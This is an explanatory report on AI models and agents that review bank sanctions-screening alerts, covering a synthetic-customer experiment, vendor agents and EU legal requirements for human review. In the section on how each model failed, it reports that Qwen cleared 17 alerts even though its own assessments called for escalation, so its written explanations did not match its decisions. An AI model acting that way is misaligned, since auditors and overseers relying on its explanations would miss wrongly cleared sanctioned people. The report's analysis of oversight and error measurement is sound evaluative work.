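Fuzzy matching raised an alert on 1,117 of the 1,200 designated customers. The table shows how many of them each reviewer wrongly cleared, first among all 1,117 and then among the 1,097 who remain after the correction described below. The last column shows how many innocent customers each reviewer escalated per 1,000 customers screened.

| Reviewer | Misses among 1,117 | Misses among 1,097 | Innocent customers escalated per 1,000 |
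|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate everything | 0 | 0 | 135.5 |
| Policy rule | 20 | 0 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek | 21 | 21 | 16.9 |
| Qwen | 25 | 24 | 7.0 |
| Gemma | 17 | 17 | 0.6 |

In the pre-registered analysis, the models missed 1.5% to 2.2% of the designated people and the policy rule missed 1.8%. The upper ends of the confidence intervals for the difference ranged from 0.8 to 1.7 percentage points, so all three models passed. Compared with the policy rule, DeepSeek sent 31% fewer innocent customers to level 2, Qwen 71% fewer and Gemma 98% fewer. Gemma escalated 7 of the 1,653 innocent customers with alerts, while the policy rule escalated 298.

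Those 298 were all near-name customers. Huyut deliberately made exact birth-date matches with designated people common, but few real customers have them, so a bank with complete dates would probably save less. A bank with many missing dates might save more, because a date rule can't clear customers without dates. But their names would be the only evidence, and the experiment did not test the models on records without dates.

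### The 21 customers with the wrong dates

The policy rule should not have missed anyone, because it cleared only customers with conflicting dates, and Huyut had not meant to give any designated customer a conflicting date. He traced all the misses to one part of the program that generated the customers. To introduce a small error, the program changed one digit of the day of birth. If the result was day 0 or a day after the 28th, it used the 18th instead. A listed birth date of 30 May could therefore become 18 May, which the policy rule treated as conflicting because both digits of the day had changed.

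This affected 21 of the 600 designated customers who were supposed to have small errors. Fuzzy matching raised an alert on 20 of them, and the policy rule cleared all 20, as the policy required. DeepSeek and Gemma escalated all 20, and Qwen escalated 19. The models matched the rule's miss rate only because they did not follow the policy on these customers.

Without them, the rule missed nobody and the models missed 1.6% to 2.2%. The upper ends of the intervals rose to between 2.5 and 3.2 points, so no model passed the test. The lower ends were all above zero, so the models did worse than the rule, though the size of the gap is uncertain.

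Huyut removed these customers after seeing the results, the kind of choice that pre-registration is supposed to expose. He reports both analyses and says which came later. The later analysis is more convincing because the excluded customers did not meet his own specification. The rule's perfect score is less impressive than it looks because it could hardly fail: Huyut built the designated customers so that the policy would never clear them, and the rule applies the policy's test for dates exactly.

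Real records may also contain errors that the policy doesn't account for. A clerk could type 18 instead of 30, and the policy rule would clear a designated person whom the models would probably escalate. If about 2% of a bank's designated customers had errors like this, the rule and the models would miss roughly the same number. Nobody knows the real share, and the experiment can't measure it.

The mistake had already affected the pilot, where two customers raised the rule's miss rate from zero to 1.8%, but Huyut didn't investigate. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had written the experiment's code, all of which Huyut reviewed, and it later helped to trace the mistake. He now recommends that such experiments include a rule that should make no errors, and that any miss it makes be traced before the main run.

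### How each model failed

The models had similar miss rates but made different mistakes. Huyut sorted the misses by what each model had said about the name and the date. This analysis was not in his pre-registered plan, and it leaves out the 21 customers.

| Model | Misses | Said the dates conflicted | Said the names were different | Cleared despite its own assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 21 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
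| Qwen | 24 | 6 | 1 | 17 |
| Gemma | 17 | 6 | 11 | 0 |

DeepSeek mostly had trouble with dates. Of the 21 designated people it cleared, 20 had a small date error that the policy explicitly allows. Smith and colleagues found the same weakness with a prompt that made no exception for small errors. Because it also appeared under Huyut's policy, which does make that exception, clearer instructions may not be enough to solve the problem. DeepSeek escalated all 20 customers whose dates really conflicted, so it wasn't simply too strict about dates.

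Gemma more often misjudged names, treating some with a changed word order or a typing error as different names. This tendency may also explain why it was so good at clearing the near-name customers, which kept its workload low. The older and much smaller Gemma model that Gopal and colleagues tested did the opposite, accepting most of the false pairs as matches. A bank therefore can't use an earlier model's errors to predict those of a newer model in the same family.

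Qwen's failure is the most troubling for anyone who relies on a model's explanations. In 17 of its 24 misses, its assessments of the name and date required escalation, but it cleared the alert. If it did this with Tarek Selmani, it would label Tarek a variant of Tariq and the one-year difference in birth year a minor discrepancy, then clear him anyway. An auditor who read only the explanation would find a correct analysis and might never notice that the decision was wrong.

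The models' decisions followed from their own assessments in at least 98.6% of alerts. That figure alone would probably satisfy a bank, but the rare contradictions caused most of Qwen's misses. Huyut had asked for the assessments separately, so software could detect the contradictions by comparing each decision with its assessments.

Models that review code can contradict themselves too. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) used GPT-4o to check whether models' explanations, including its own, supported their verdicts. On one set of programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 60 explanations that contradicted its verdict or were too vague to support it, and 89 with a longer prompt that also covered repairing the code. Asking a model to write more about an alert might therefore make its explanation less consistent with its decision.

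### Dates for a rule, names for a model

The policy contains one question about dates and another about names. Once a bank has defined which small errors it tolerates, a rule can compare dates instantly and without mistakes. The models described the relationship between the dates correctly in 98.3% to 98.5% of alerts, making about 16 errors per 1,000. They took 1.4 to 9.4 seconds per alert, depending on the model.

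The policy rule couldn't evaluate names, so it escalated every near-name customer with an alert. Most of the work the models saved was on these customers.

Huyut therefore suggests, but didn't test, having a rule compare the dates and the model judge only the names. The system would clear an alert on the name alone only if the model was confident and the customer's name wasn't a near-transliteration of the listed one.

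His results suggest that if a rule had judged the dates, DeepSeek's misses might have fallen from 21 to 3 and Gemma's from 17 to 11. Qwen's might have fallen from 24 to 18, or to 1 if software had also escalated the alerts on which Qwen's decision contradicted its assessment. These rough estimates are optimistic because a model that misjudged the date may also have misjudged the name.

The condition about transliterations could also eliminate much of the saving. The near-name customers had surnames that resembled listed ones, so a cautious system would escalate many of them again. A less cautious system would have to reliably distinguish a near-transliteration from a similar but different surname, which Gemma sometimes failed to do.

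### The designated people no reviewer saw

The fuzzy matching used for screening raised no alert on 83 of the 1,200 designated people, while the models each wrongly cleared between 17 and 25. The misses came almost entirely from Turkish spellings.

| Form of the name | Found by fuzzy matching | Found with embeddings added |
|---|---|---|
| As on the list | 100% | 100% |
| Alias | 100% | 100% |
| Changed word order or a missing part | 100% | 100% |
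| Typing errors | 99% | 99.5% |
| Turkish spelling of a Cyrillic name | 90.5% | 96% |
| Turkish spelling of an Arabic-origin name | 69% | 74% |

Abd al-Rahman shows why Arabic-origin names are difficult. In Arabic, the "l" of "al" is pronounced like the "r" that follows it, and the usual Turkish spelling, Abdurrahman, is a single word that roughly matches this pronunciation. The two spellings score only 69.2 on the edit-distance measure used for Tarek Selmani if the hyphen is replaced with a space. A matching surname would raise the score for the full name, but not always enough.

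Embeddings recovered more than half of the missing Cyrillic names but only about a sixth of the missing Arabic-origin ones. Huyut notes that the list entries for people with Cyrillic names often included the original script, which the embeddings could use.

The reviewer's misses add to these losses. Fuzzy matching found 69% of the people with Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names. If a reviewer escalated 98% of those, which is close to the models' overall rate, the bank would catch about 68% of all such people. The 98% is an assumption, since Huyut doesn't report the models' misses for each kind of name. Of 200 such people, screening would miss 62 and the reviewer about 3. A perfect reviewer would raise the share caught only to 69%, while adding embeddings and keeping the same reviewer would raise it to about 73%.

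Better screening helps only if the reviewer escalates the right people from the added alerts. The embeddings raised alerts on 22 more designated people, but the policy rule escalated only two more than before. It cleared most of the others because their fuzzy scores were below 85. The models judged the names themselves and escalated 20 to 22 more people than they had without embeddings. But once Huyut removed the customers with the wrong dates, the models did not demonstrably escalate more designated people than the rule, because their own misses cancelled out the gain.

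Tests of real systems show the same weakness, though they give no figure for Turkish spellings. Finansinspektionen (2024), Sweden's financial supervisor, found that no bank it tested detected every listed name. The banks did significantly worse with altered names than with exact ones, particularly when screening customers. In a similar review by the Finnish Financial Supervisory Authority, only seven companies did well in customer screening when names were altered, and most participants had room to improve.

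### How far the results apply

These percentages may not hold for a bank's own alerts. Huyut generated the spelling variants and typing errors by rule, and real ones will differ. He included only individuals with a recorded date of birth, but many payments don't include one. The models also saw only the two records, so the study doesn't test an agent that can look for more evidence.

The mix of customers was also unrealistic, because about 40% of those with alerts were designated people. *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time With Human-In-The-Loop Guidance* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 11,846 real name-screening cases from TikTok Pay, a payment service, and only 156 of them (1.3%) were true matches.

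Suppose a bank had the same numbers of true and false matches, and the error rates from Huyut's corrected analysis still applied. Gemma would escalate about 2,060 fewer innocent customers than the policy rule and miss two or three more designated people. At the earlier figures of $50 per review and $377,700 per miss, it would save about $103,000 in reviews and add about $913,000 in expected penalties. Gemma would be worth using in place of the rule only if a level 2 review cost more than about $440, or if a miss cost less than about $43,000. The calculation is rough, but it shows that a 98% reduction in workload can still cost more than it saves when the alternative is a rule that misses almost nobody.

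Huyut tested three models of moderate size with their reasoning switched off. Larger models, or the same ones with reasoning switched on, might make fewer mistakes. That isn't certain, since some strong models in the OpenSanctions test missed more true matches than weaker ones did.

Huyut, the study's only author, works for Kuveyt Türk, a bank that could benefit from cheaper alert review. He received no grant and says the views are his own. His employment is a reason for others to repeat the work, but he reported the mistake that overturned his most favourable result and published the code, the synthetic customers and every model's answers.

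The lack of human reviewers also limits what the safety test can show. Axelsson stresses that a non-inferiority test is informative only if it compares the new method with a well-established standard. The policy rule is a good standard for comparing dates, but banks now rely on analysts to judge names. Replacing analysts with one of these models would let more designated people through if analysts miss 1% of true matches, but fewer if they miss 5%.

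## AI agents in banks: recommending a decision or closing the alert

A bank can give an AI agent some of the work of reviewing alerts and leave the rest to people. The ways of dividing the work can be ranked by how much the bank delegates, from collecting evidence up to freezing an account.

| Rung | What the agent does | What an unnoticed mistake leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | Collects records, documents and news about the customer | A person decides on incomplete or wrong evidence |
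| Recommending | Proposes clearing or escalating, with reasons | A person confirms a bad proposal |
| Closing low-risk alerts | Clears some alerts by itself | A designated person's payment or account goes through |
| Holding a payment | Stops the money until a person has looked | An innocent customer waits |
| Freezing or reporting | Blocks the assets, or tells the authority about a match | An innocent customer loses access to her money |

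The risk to the bank rises unevenly as an agent gets more authority. Wrongly closing an alert can put the bank in breach of sanctions, while wrongly holding a payment mostly harms the customer, and a person can still release the money. Firms that screen payments in real time already hold them when the software raises an alert. A bank might therefore reasonably let an agent hold payments before it lets the agent close alerts. Releasing a held payment amounts to closing the alert, so it carries the same risk.

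Agents that only gather evidence are the least controversial. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (2026) describes an agent that searches for negative news about a person, scores what it finds and explains each score, so human reviewers can decide whether to escalate. Incore Bank in Switzerland is testing how much identity-checking work agents can do before a person makes the final decision, according to PYMNTS's *Incore Bank’s AI Hits 99% Accuracy on KYC Checks*.

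It is often hard to tell whether a product only recommends decisions or closes alerts itself. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advises treating claims of AI adoption at banks skeptically, partly because the terms have no clear definition. Banks can configure some products to do either. One is an agent from the vendor Sigma360, according to Help Net Security's *Sigma360 AI Investigator Agent reduces manual reviews* (2025). A bank that began with analysts confirming every decision could later remove that step by changing the configuration.

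### One alert through the FIS agent

FIS, an American company that supplies banks with software for recording accounts and payments, has built an agent that handles money-laundering alerts. Monitoring software raises these alerts when a customer's transactions look unusual. The agent is built on Anthropic's Claude models. FIS announced it in May 2026 and made it available to any US-based bank in October. Amalgamated Bank in New York helped design it and is now deploying it.

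Take an invented florist whose cash deposits triple in February. The descriptions by FIS (2026) suggest that the bank would handle the alert like this:

1. The agent looks up what kind of customer she is, how she has used the account before and what activity the bank expects.
2. It collects the relevant records, documents and cheque images from the bank's systems.
3. It compares the deposits with known patterns of money laundering.
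4. It writes a summary, links each statement to its source, and recommends a decision with reasons.
5. An analyst reviews the case. It can't close without her explicit confirmation, and the system logs the recommendation, the reasoning and her decision.

If the florist's deposits also tripled last February, the agent might recommend closing the alert, because Valentine's Day explains the increase. If she deposited $9,600, $9,800 and $9,700 on successive days, it should recommend a fuller investigation, because US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 and she may be trying to stay below that limit. The agent can also help draft a suspicious activity report (SAR), which a US bank files with the government.

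Amalgamated expects the agent to cut level 1 review time by more than 90%, level 2 investigation time by about 98% and the time spent writing SAR narratives by more than 80%. The bank made these projections by comparing its current work with what it expects the agent to do, and The Paypers (2026) points out that they are not results from live use. In November, PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* still reported the 98% as a projection.

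If the projections come true, analysts may have little time to check the agent's work. FIS cites an estimate that analysts spend 40% to 60% of an investigation assembling data. Even at the upper end, an agent that assembled all the data would save only 60% of the time. To save 98%, the bank would also have to cut the time spent on analysis and writing to a twentieth. A five-hour investigation would then take six minutes. That may be enough to confirm a well-documented explanation for a florist's deposits, but the analyst would be relying on the agent's analysis instead of doing her own. The estimate covers the whole industry, so Amalgamated's analysts may divide their time differently.

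In May, FIS listed three measures for evaluating the agent: cost per case, low-value manual work and review time. All three could improve even if analysts accepted more of the agent's mistakes.

### What carries over to sanctions

The evidence gathering, source links and log would be just as useful for sanctions alerts. In Tarek Selmani's case, the agent could link its summary to the passport scan so the analyst could check it herself.

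The confirmation step also carries over to sanctions alerts, but it may work less well there. FIS cites false positive rates of 90% to 95% for money-laundering alerts, so one alert in 10 to 20 is real. If vendors are right about sanctions, only one alert in 100 is a true match. Experiments on rare targets suggest that analysts who almost never see a true match are more likely to miss one.

The agent's main evidence in the florist's case was her normal behaviour, which is a reason to doubt that someone is laundering money but almost no help in deciding whether they are the person on a sanctions list. Kursad Zafer Cire's PayPal transactions averaged $52. An agent that treated routine spending as evidence of innocence would have had a reason to clear him each time. A good record on money-laundering alerts is therefore weak evidence that an agent can safely clear sanctions alerts.

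Starling's new agent also handles money-laundering alerts, but it may have more autonomy. The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts* (2026) reports that the agent investigates an alert, writes the audit trail and issues a decision within 17 seconds. No analyst could carefully check a case in that time, so either some decisions take effect without an analyst's review or the 17 seconds don't include it. Starling hasn't disclosed how much people review the agent's decisions.

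### Vendors' agents for sanctions alerts

Nasdaq Verafin, which sells software for fighting financial crime, has an agent for sanctions alerts. *Agentic AI* (Hassouneh, 2025) explains that the agent labels each alert "Acknowledge" or "Review" and summarises the evidence on names, birth dates and locations. These labels sound like recommendations, but Hassouneh, a vice president at the company, also writes that the agent handles most alerts on its own. The two descriptions could both be true if analysts accept every "Acknowledge" without checking the alert. Hassouneh gives no error rates.

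SymphonyAI makes bolder claims about a trial at an unnamed large American financial institution. The agents worked from the institution's policies and searched public information about the people in each alert. They escalated alerts when they couldn't find enough evidence and "autonomously" cleared others, according to RegTech Analyst's *SymphonyAI agents cut sanctions workload by 90%*. Investigators had often needed more than 100 minutes per case. SymphonyAI's *90% reduction in manual effort* (2026) attributes the high number of false positives to broad name matching.

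The vendor claims that the trial cut false positives by 99%, manual work by 90% and review time by a factor of ten, and that agents and investigators agreed on more than 98% of decisions. Fifty agents running at once processed more than 300 alerts an hour, or about one per agent every ten minutes, which fits the claim about review time. It isn't clear whether the agents closed any alerts without a person's approval, since RegTech Analyst also says that their reports supported investigators' assessments.

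RegTech Analyst doesn't report the most important number, which is how many true matches the agents wrongly cleared. A Microsoft-hosted brochure for another SymphonyAI product claims 56% fewer false positives with "100% true positive retention". But a bank would need to know how many true matches that trial included. If there were ten and the product kept them all, its real miss rate could still be as high as 26%.

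### ARIA: an agent that asks for help

He et al. report error rates for ARIA, the agent TikTok Pay uses to check new customers against watchlists. Several of them work for ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, so the evaluation isn't independent. But they used real cases and counted missed matches, which makes their evidence more useful than the vendors' claims.

ARIA first judges whether the customer is the listed person. It then answers questions about its reasoning, such as what it has assumed and whether it has the relevant rule, and rates its confidence as high, moderate or low. If its confidence is moderate or low, it asks a human expert questions, up to a fixed number. It stores the expert's answers with a date and uses them in later cases.

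In one invented example, the customer is Li Xiaoming and the list entry is Li Xiao Ming, with the same birth date but no nationality. ARIA tentatively classifies them as a match, but it has no rule for a missing nationality, so it prompts the expert for the right answer and a rule. New rules can replace old ones. If an expert says that small spelling differences in Chinese names are acceptable when the birth dates agree, ARIA marks its older rule requiring identical spellings as superseded. If it can't determine whether the new rule replaces the old one or only adds an exception, it prompts the expert to clarify.

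The table shows the results with GPT-4o as the underlying model, converted from percentages into numbers of people.

| System | True matches missed (of 156) | Innocent customers flagged (of 11,690) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without guidance | 46 | 4,046 |
| ARIA, up to 1,000 questions | 17 | 2,308 |
| ARIA, no limit (3,121 questions) | 9 | 1,386 |

Expert guidance clearly helped, and much of the improvement probably came from the experts' answers themselves. A simpler agent, which asked a total of 1,000 questions when its confidence score was low, missed 20 matches, only three more than ARIA. ARIA's miss rates of 6% and 11% are well above the roughly 2% in Huyut's experiment, but ARIA used an older model and worked with real, often incomplete records.

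Human experts took about 12 minutes per case, while ARIA took less than half a minute. He and colleagues scored the experts as perfect, probably because the experts' own decisions served as the correct answers. The comparison therefore can't show how many true matches the experts missed.

The nine remaining misses illustrate a limit of letting an agent decide when to ask for help, since it won't ask about mistakes it doesn't recognise. ARIA could ask any number of questions, and it asked about one for every four cases. It probably rated its confidence as high in the cases where it missed someone, because it would otherwise have asked.

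Letting an agent act on matches without human review is risky because it can harm the people it wrongly flags. On TikTok Pay, a match usually prevents the customer from opening an account. ARIA's best run flagged 1,533 people, 147 of them correctly. Escalating them to a reviewer would take time, but freezing their accounts automatically would harm almost 1,400 innocent people. None of the companies discussed here says that its agent freezes assets or reports matches by itself.

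### Why 98% agreement doesn't mean an agent is safe

SymphonyAI's 98% doesn't show that its agent catches true matches, because a program that cleared every alert could score higher. On TikTok Pay's cases, such a program would agree with the experts 98.7% of the time but miss all 156 true matches. ARIA's best run agreed with the experts less often, 88.2% of the time, but caught 147 of the matches.

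Agreement with analysts is misleading because it counts both kinds of mistake equally, and nearly all alerts are false. The table compares three invented systems on 10,000 alerts, of which 100 are true. For simplicity, it assumes that the analysts got every alert right.

| System | True matches missed | Innocent customers escalated | Agreement with analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clears everything | 100 | 0 | 99.0% |
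| Misses half the matches | 50 | 50 | 99.0% |
| Misses nobody | 0 | 200 | 98.0% |

The safest system has the lowest agreement with analysts. SymphonyAI's other headline figure doesn't show whether its agents caught the true matches either. If they had cleared 99% of the 9,900 false alerts and also all 100 true matches, they would still have agreed with analysts on 98.01% of decisions. Nothing suggests that they did this, and the trial may have included a higher share of true matches, but the published figures don't rule it out.

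An agent trained on past decisions can agree with analysts more often because it has learned their mistakes, such as PayPal's repeated dismissals of alerts. ARIA could pick up a mistake faster, because it stores experts' advice as rules. If Bank of Scotland's reviewer had wrongly told ARIA that removal from the EU list also ends UK sanctions, it might have applied that advice to every later customer in the same position until another expert corrected it. He et al. acknowledge that wrong answers from experts could significantly reduce ARIA's performance.

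Comparing agents with analysts is still useful if the bank looks at the cases where they disagree. Osman Saçarçelik, who heads anti-money-laundering standards at the German bank Commerzbank, told Ifrim (2026) that banks can run a model in "shadow mode", comparing its output with human decisions without affecting live cases. When the agent would have escalated an alert that an analyst cleared, a third reviewer should decide who was right without knowing which decision was the agent's. Every such case lowers the agent's agreement rate, even if the agent has found a designated person whom the analyst missed.

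Shadow mode can't reveal matches that the agent and the analyst both missed, so a bank also needs tests with planted matches.

### Should an agent ever close an alert?

KPMG says that regulators won't accept AI as the final actor on a case, but it doesn't cite a rule. Its *Mind the gaps*, which draws on interviews with 20 compliance leaders, quotes a specialist at a large bank who says that a computer can't be the last actor in the audit log for a decision on a suspicious activity report. That decision calls for a different judgment from clearing a customer who shares a name with a listed person.

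KPMG sells services that include human investigators, so it has an interest in whether people or agents close alerts. It reports that agents are eliminating 80% to 90% of false sanctions alerts. Unless people confirm each of those decisions, agents already make the final decision on most alerts.

Saçarçelik of Commerzbank gives a better reason for keeping people in charge. He says supervisors increasingly want to know how a bank reached an outcome and who could challenge it, as well as the outcome itself. A bank could have a low false positive rate and still be unable to explain why its system flagged one customer and not another. He thinks the realistic uses of language models in risk-related work are preparatory, such as research and drafting, with experts checking the output and remaining accountable. "AI augments our work, but all judgments remain with our team", says his colleague Hans-Georg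 Beyer, a former head of compliance at the bank, in a McKinsey report.

The independent evidence also supports caution. Huyut concludes that people need to review a model's clearances but not its escalations. An escalated alert goes to an investigator anyway, while a wrongly cleared one may never be checked again. But when 99% of alerts are false, a good agent clears nearly all of them, so people would still have to review nearly every alert. The bank then saves time only if the agent makes each review shorter.

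McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* describes agents that take sanctions investigations from alert to closure. In this setup, people handle only the most complex exceptions and escalations, typically less than 15% to 20% of cases, and check a sample of the rest. McKinsey says each person can supervise 20 or more agents, and claims productivity gains of 200% to 2,000%. It advises banks on adopting such systems, and the article doesn't report how often the agents miss true matches.

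There are better arguments for autonomous closure than productivity. If automation bias leads an analyst to stop checking the agent's proposals, her confirmation adds delay but little safety. Delay keeps innocent customers waiting, and slow alert handling contributed to breaches at Citibank's London branch.

A bank could also use the time it saves to screen more widely. In Huyut's experiment, fuzzy matching raised an alert on 93% of designated customers. If analysts reviewed those alerts and missed 1% of the matches, the bank would catch about 92% of designated customers. If it instead lowered its threshold enough to flag 97% and let an agent with a 2% miss rate decide every alert, it would catch about 95%, even though the agent misses a larger share of matches than the analysts. The 1% and 97% are invented, but the example shows that requiring human review of every alert can let more designated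 people through if it forces the bank to keep its threshold high.

McKinsey gave more modest figures in October 2026. It now estimates that agents could reduce human effort in money-laundering investigations by 30% to 50%, and says some banks have cut processing time by more than 40%, according to The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*. Productivity has roughly doubled in projects that McKinsey worked on, mostly at European banks, according to CafeF's *McKinsey*, a Vietnamese news report. That gain of about 100% is about half the low end of McKinsey's earlier range. These results come from McKinsey's own work with banks, so they aren't independent measurements.

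According to CafeF, McKinsey also found that agents do worse on tasks that require judgment, such as deciding whether negative news is about the right person. Alert review often depends on that decision.

The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption*, another October report, says that agents were 72% to 100% consistent in published evaluations. At the low end, about one run in four gave a different answer to the same input. One bank required at least 80% accuracy and 70% consistency from an agent that helps with new customers. Those minimums would be useless for sanctions alerts, because a program that cleared every alert would be about 99% accurate and perfectly consistent.

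A bank can reduce the harm from inconsistency by running the agent twice on each alert and escalating the alert if the answers differ. This would catch some random mistakes, but not those the agent makes every time. It would also be fairly cheap. In McKinsey's example of a customer service task, running the model accounts for only 20% to 25% of the variable cost, while human oversight accounts for 70% to 75%.

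The cost of oversight gives banks a strong reason to check only a sample of an agent's decisions. McKinsey recommended sampling as a way to save money in an earlier article, but now warns that reducing checks in regulated work is a decision about compliance and risk as well as efficiency. It expects that 30% to 50% of an agent network may have to work on quality assurance and traceability. It also says that having a person in the loop is "no longer sufficient".

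Much of this dispute depends on how many of an agent's wrong clearances a confirming analyst would catch, and neither KPMG nor McKinsey gives a figure. Removing her would be reckless if she catches most of them. But if she catches only a fifth, the bank might prevent more breaches by having her instead investigate the extra alerts that a lower screening threshold would produce.

A bank that lets an agent close alerts on its own still has to decide which alerts are low-risk. The agent's own confidence is a poor basis for this, as ARIA's misses suggest. A fixed rule about birth dates, like the one Huyut tested, would be safer, but many records lack a birth date.

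An agent could find the missing date by reading the passport in the account file, but it would only gather evidence. The rule, which anyone can read, would then compare the dates and determine whether to close the alert. The agent might open the wrong person's file, so the bank should have software check that the account number and the name on the passport belong to the customer in the alert. The evidence so far doesn't justify closing an alert without a person if there is no reliable date, or if the decision depends on whether two spellings are the same name or whether sanctions still apply.

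## What the law requires of human reviewers in the EU and the US

From 10 July 2027, EU law will require a person to take part in some of the decisions banks make about customers with the help of AI. US law has no such requirement for sanctions alerts, but it holds a bank liable for a missed match whether a person or an AI made the decision. Neither EU nor US law directly settles whether an AI agent may clear an alert on its own.

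### Which decisions need a person

Article 76(5) of the European Union's anti-money-laundering regulation allows firms to make decisions through automated processes or AI systems on three conditions:

1. The system uses only data that the firm obtained through customer due diligence, the checks it must make on who its customers are and what they do.
2. Certain decisions are "subject to meaningful human intervention", to ensure that they are accurate and appropriate.
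3. The customer can obtain an explanation of the decision and can challenge it, except where it concerns a report of suspicious activity to the authorities.

The first condition may restrict an agent that searches the web. News a bank looks up for due diligence probably qualifies, but data it bought for marketing would not.

The second condition applies to decisions to take on or refuse a customer, end a customer relationship, carry out or refuse an occasional transaction (one for somebody who has no lasting relationship with the firm), or raise or lower the level of due diligence. The article doesn't define "meaningful", but an analyst who confirms an agent's proposal without looking at it can't ensure that it is accurate. Experiments on automation bias suggest that analysts could often confirm proposals this way.

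The right to an explanation appears to be broader, because the third condition isn't limited to the decisions in the second. A customer whose payment an agent holds might therefore be entitled to an explanation even if no person had to be involved. She has to ask for it, but she may not know to ask, because Article 76(5) doesn't require the bank to tell her that it has made an automated decision. If the bank has also reported her to the authorities as suspicious, it isn't allowed to tell her about the report.

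### Is clearing an alert one of those decisions?

The best argument that clearing an alert can count as a decision under Article 76(5) starts from Article 20, which makes checking customers against sanctions lists part of due diligence. A bank that can't complete its due diligence must refuse the customer. If an agent clears the only alert on a new applicant and the account then opens automatically, the agent has in effect decided to accept the applicant. Article 76(5) covers decisions in a customer's favour as well as refusals, so it would cover this one.

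Huyut points out that, if this argument is right, a model that sends fewer alerts to people also reduces human intervention in decisions to clear customers. In his experiment, the software flagged 2,770 customers whose correct treatment was unambiguous, and Gemma cleared 1,663 of them, including 17 designated people. Nobody would have reviewed those 1,663 if the bank had let Gemma close alerts.

Huyut recommends that people review a sample of the cleared alerts. Sampling may not satisfy the regulation, which requires "meaningful" human intervention for "any decision" of the listed kinds. A bank could argue that a decision is "subject to" intervention if a person has the power to step in, even if she rarely does. That reading is hard to reconcile with "meaningful", because it would allow a bank to employ one supervisor who never opens a file.

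The main argument on the other side is that Article 76(5) doesn't mention alerts. Clearing an alert establishes only that the applicant and the sanctioned person are different people, and a bank needs other facts before it takes on a customer. The sanctions check is one of nine due diligence measures listed in Article 20. A person who decides on the application after seeing the results of all nine has intervened in the decision, even if an agent produced some of the results. For that intervention to be meaningful, though, she would need to know that there had been an alert and why the agent cleared it.

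The regulation is also ambiguous about existing customers. It refers to a decision "to enter or refuse to enter into or maintain a business relationship". If "refuse" applies to "maintain", a person must be involved when the bank ends a relationship but not when it continues one, so clearing an alert on an existing customer would fall outside the rule. If "refuse" does not apply to "maintain", continuing the relationship is also a listed decision. Huyut's paraphrase follows the second reading.

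The second reading seems to require human intervention even for customers whose checks raise no alert, which is an odd result. Banks must recheck existing customers whenever the authorities list somebody new. If keeping a customer after a cleared alert is a decision to maintain the relationship, keeping a customer after a check that raised no alert seems to be such a decision too. A bank with 300,000 customers would then need 300,000 human interventions after every new listing. One could limit the rule to customers with alerts, since an alert gives the bank a specific reason for doubt, but the wording doesn't make that distinction.

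| What an agent does alone | Does Article 76(5) require a person? |
|---|---|
| Refuses an applicant because of a possible match | Yes |
| Closes an existing customer's account | Yes |
| Clears an applicant, whose account then opens automatically | Probably |
| Clears an applicant, whose file a person then reviews | That person's review may be enough |
| Clears an existing customer | Probably not, but the wording is ambiguous |
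| Clears an existing customer's payment | Probably not, because it isn't an occasional transaction |

The regulation doesn't apply yet, so no bank has had to defend either reading. Until a court or supervisor settles the question, a cautious bank would have a person review the alert before opening an account for a flagged applicant. Much of the routine work comes from alerts on existing customers, and the legal case for letting an AI agent close those alerts on its own is stronger.

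The regulation may also make it easier to decide alerts by a fixed rule. Except in some lower-risk cases, banks will have to collect each customer's full date of birth, which many current records lack, as well as place of birth, nationalities and all names. This will take time, because banks may wait up to five years between updates for ordinary customers and one year for high-risk ones. Banks may still have incomplete information on people sending money from other banks.

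### Data protection and the AI Act

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

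Freezing an innocent customer's account would clearly have such an effect, and so would many refusals to open one. Clearing an alert normally would not, because the customer keeps using the account. Article 22 therefore protects people against false matches far more than it protects the public against missed matches. According to the recitals of the European Union's anti-money-laundering regulation, which explain the purpose of its rules, banks may use automated decisions of the kind Article 22 describes. They must then follow the safeguards in the regulation's Article 76(5) and in data protection law.

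A decision can fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if an analyst signs off on it. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. The same reasoning could apply to an agent's recommendation to refuse a customer if the analyst almost always agrees with such recommendations.

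The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and sanctions screening is probably not one of them. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a machine, or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act (Council of the EU, 2024). The entries on private financial services cover systems that assess people's creditworthiness or price their life and health insurance, not systems that check whether customers are on a sanctions list. Another entry covers systems used by or on behalf of law enforcement authorities, but a bank screens customers to meet its own legal duties. A bank that matched customers' photographs against a database of listed people's faces would also have to consider the entry on biometric identification.

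The 2026 amendments don't appear to change this. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they postpone the duties for high-risk systems, ban systems that generate certain sexual material and simplify paperwork for smaller companies. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028, depending on the type of system. The amendments also narrow the definition of a safety component, so banking software is even less likely to count as part of a dangerous product.

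Two other changes could matter to a bank that uses an agent. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), firms using AI must take measures to help their staff understand it, whether or not the system is high-risk. The recitals also describe a wider legal basis for processing sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, where this is strictly necessary. A bank might need such data to check whether its agent flags more innocent customers from one ethnic group.

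### Ten seconds for a payment

Reviewers have even less time to intervene in payments. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), known as the Instant Payments Regulation, requires banks to offer instant transfers in euros. The money must reach the recipient's account within ten seconds, as Mondaq's *Instant payments regulation* (2024) explains. An analyst can't open a customer's file and compare it with a list entry in that time.

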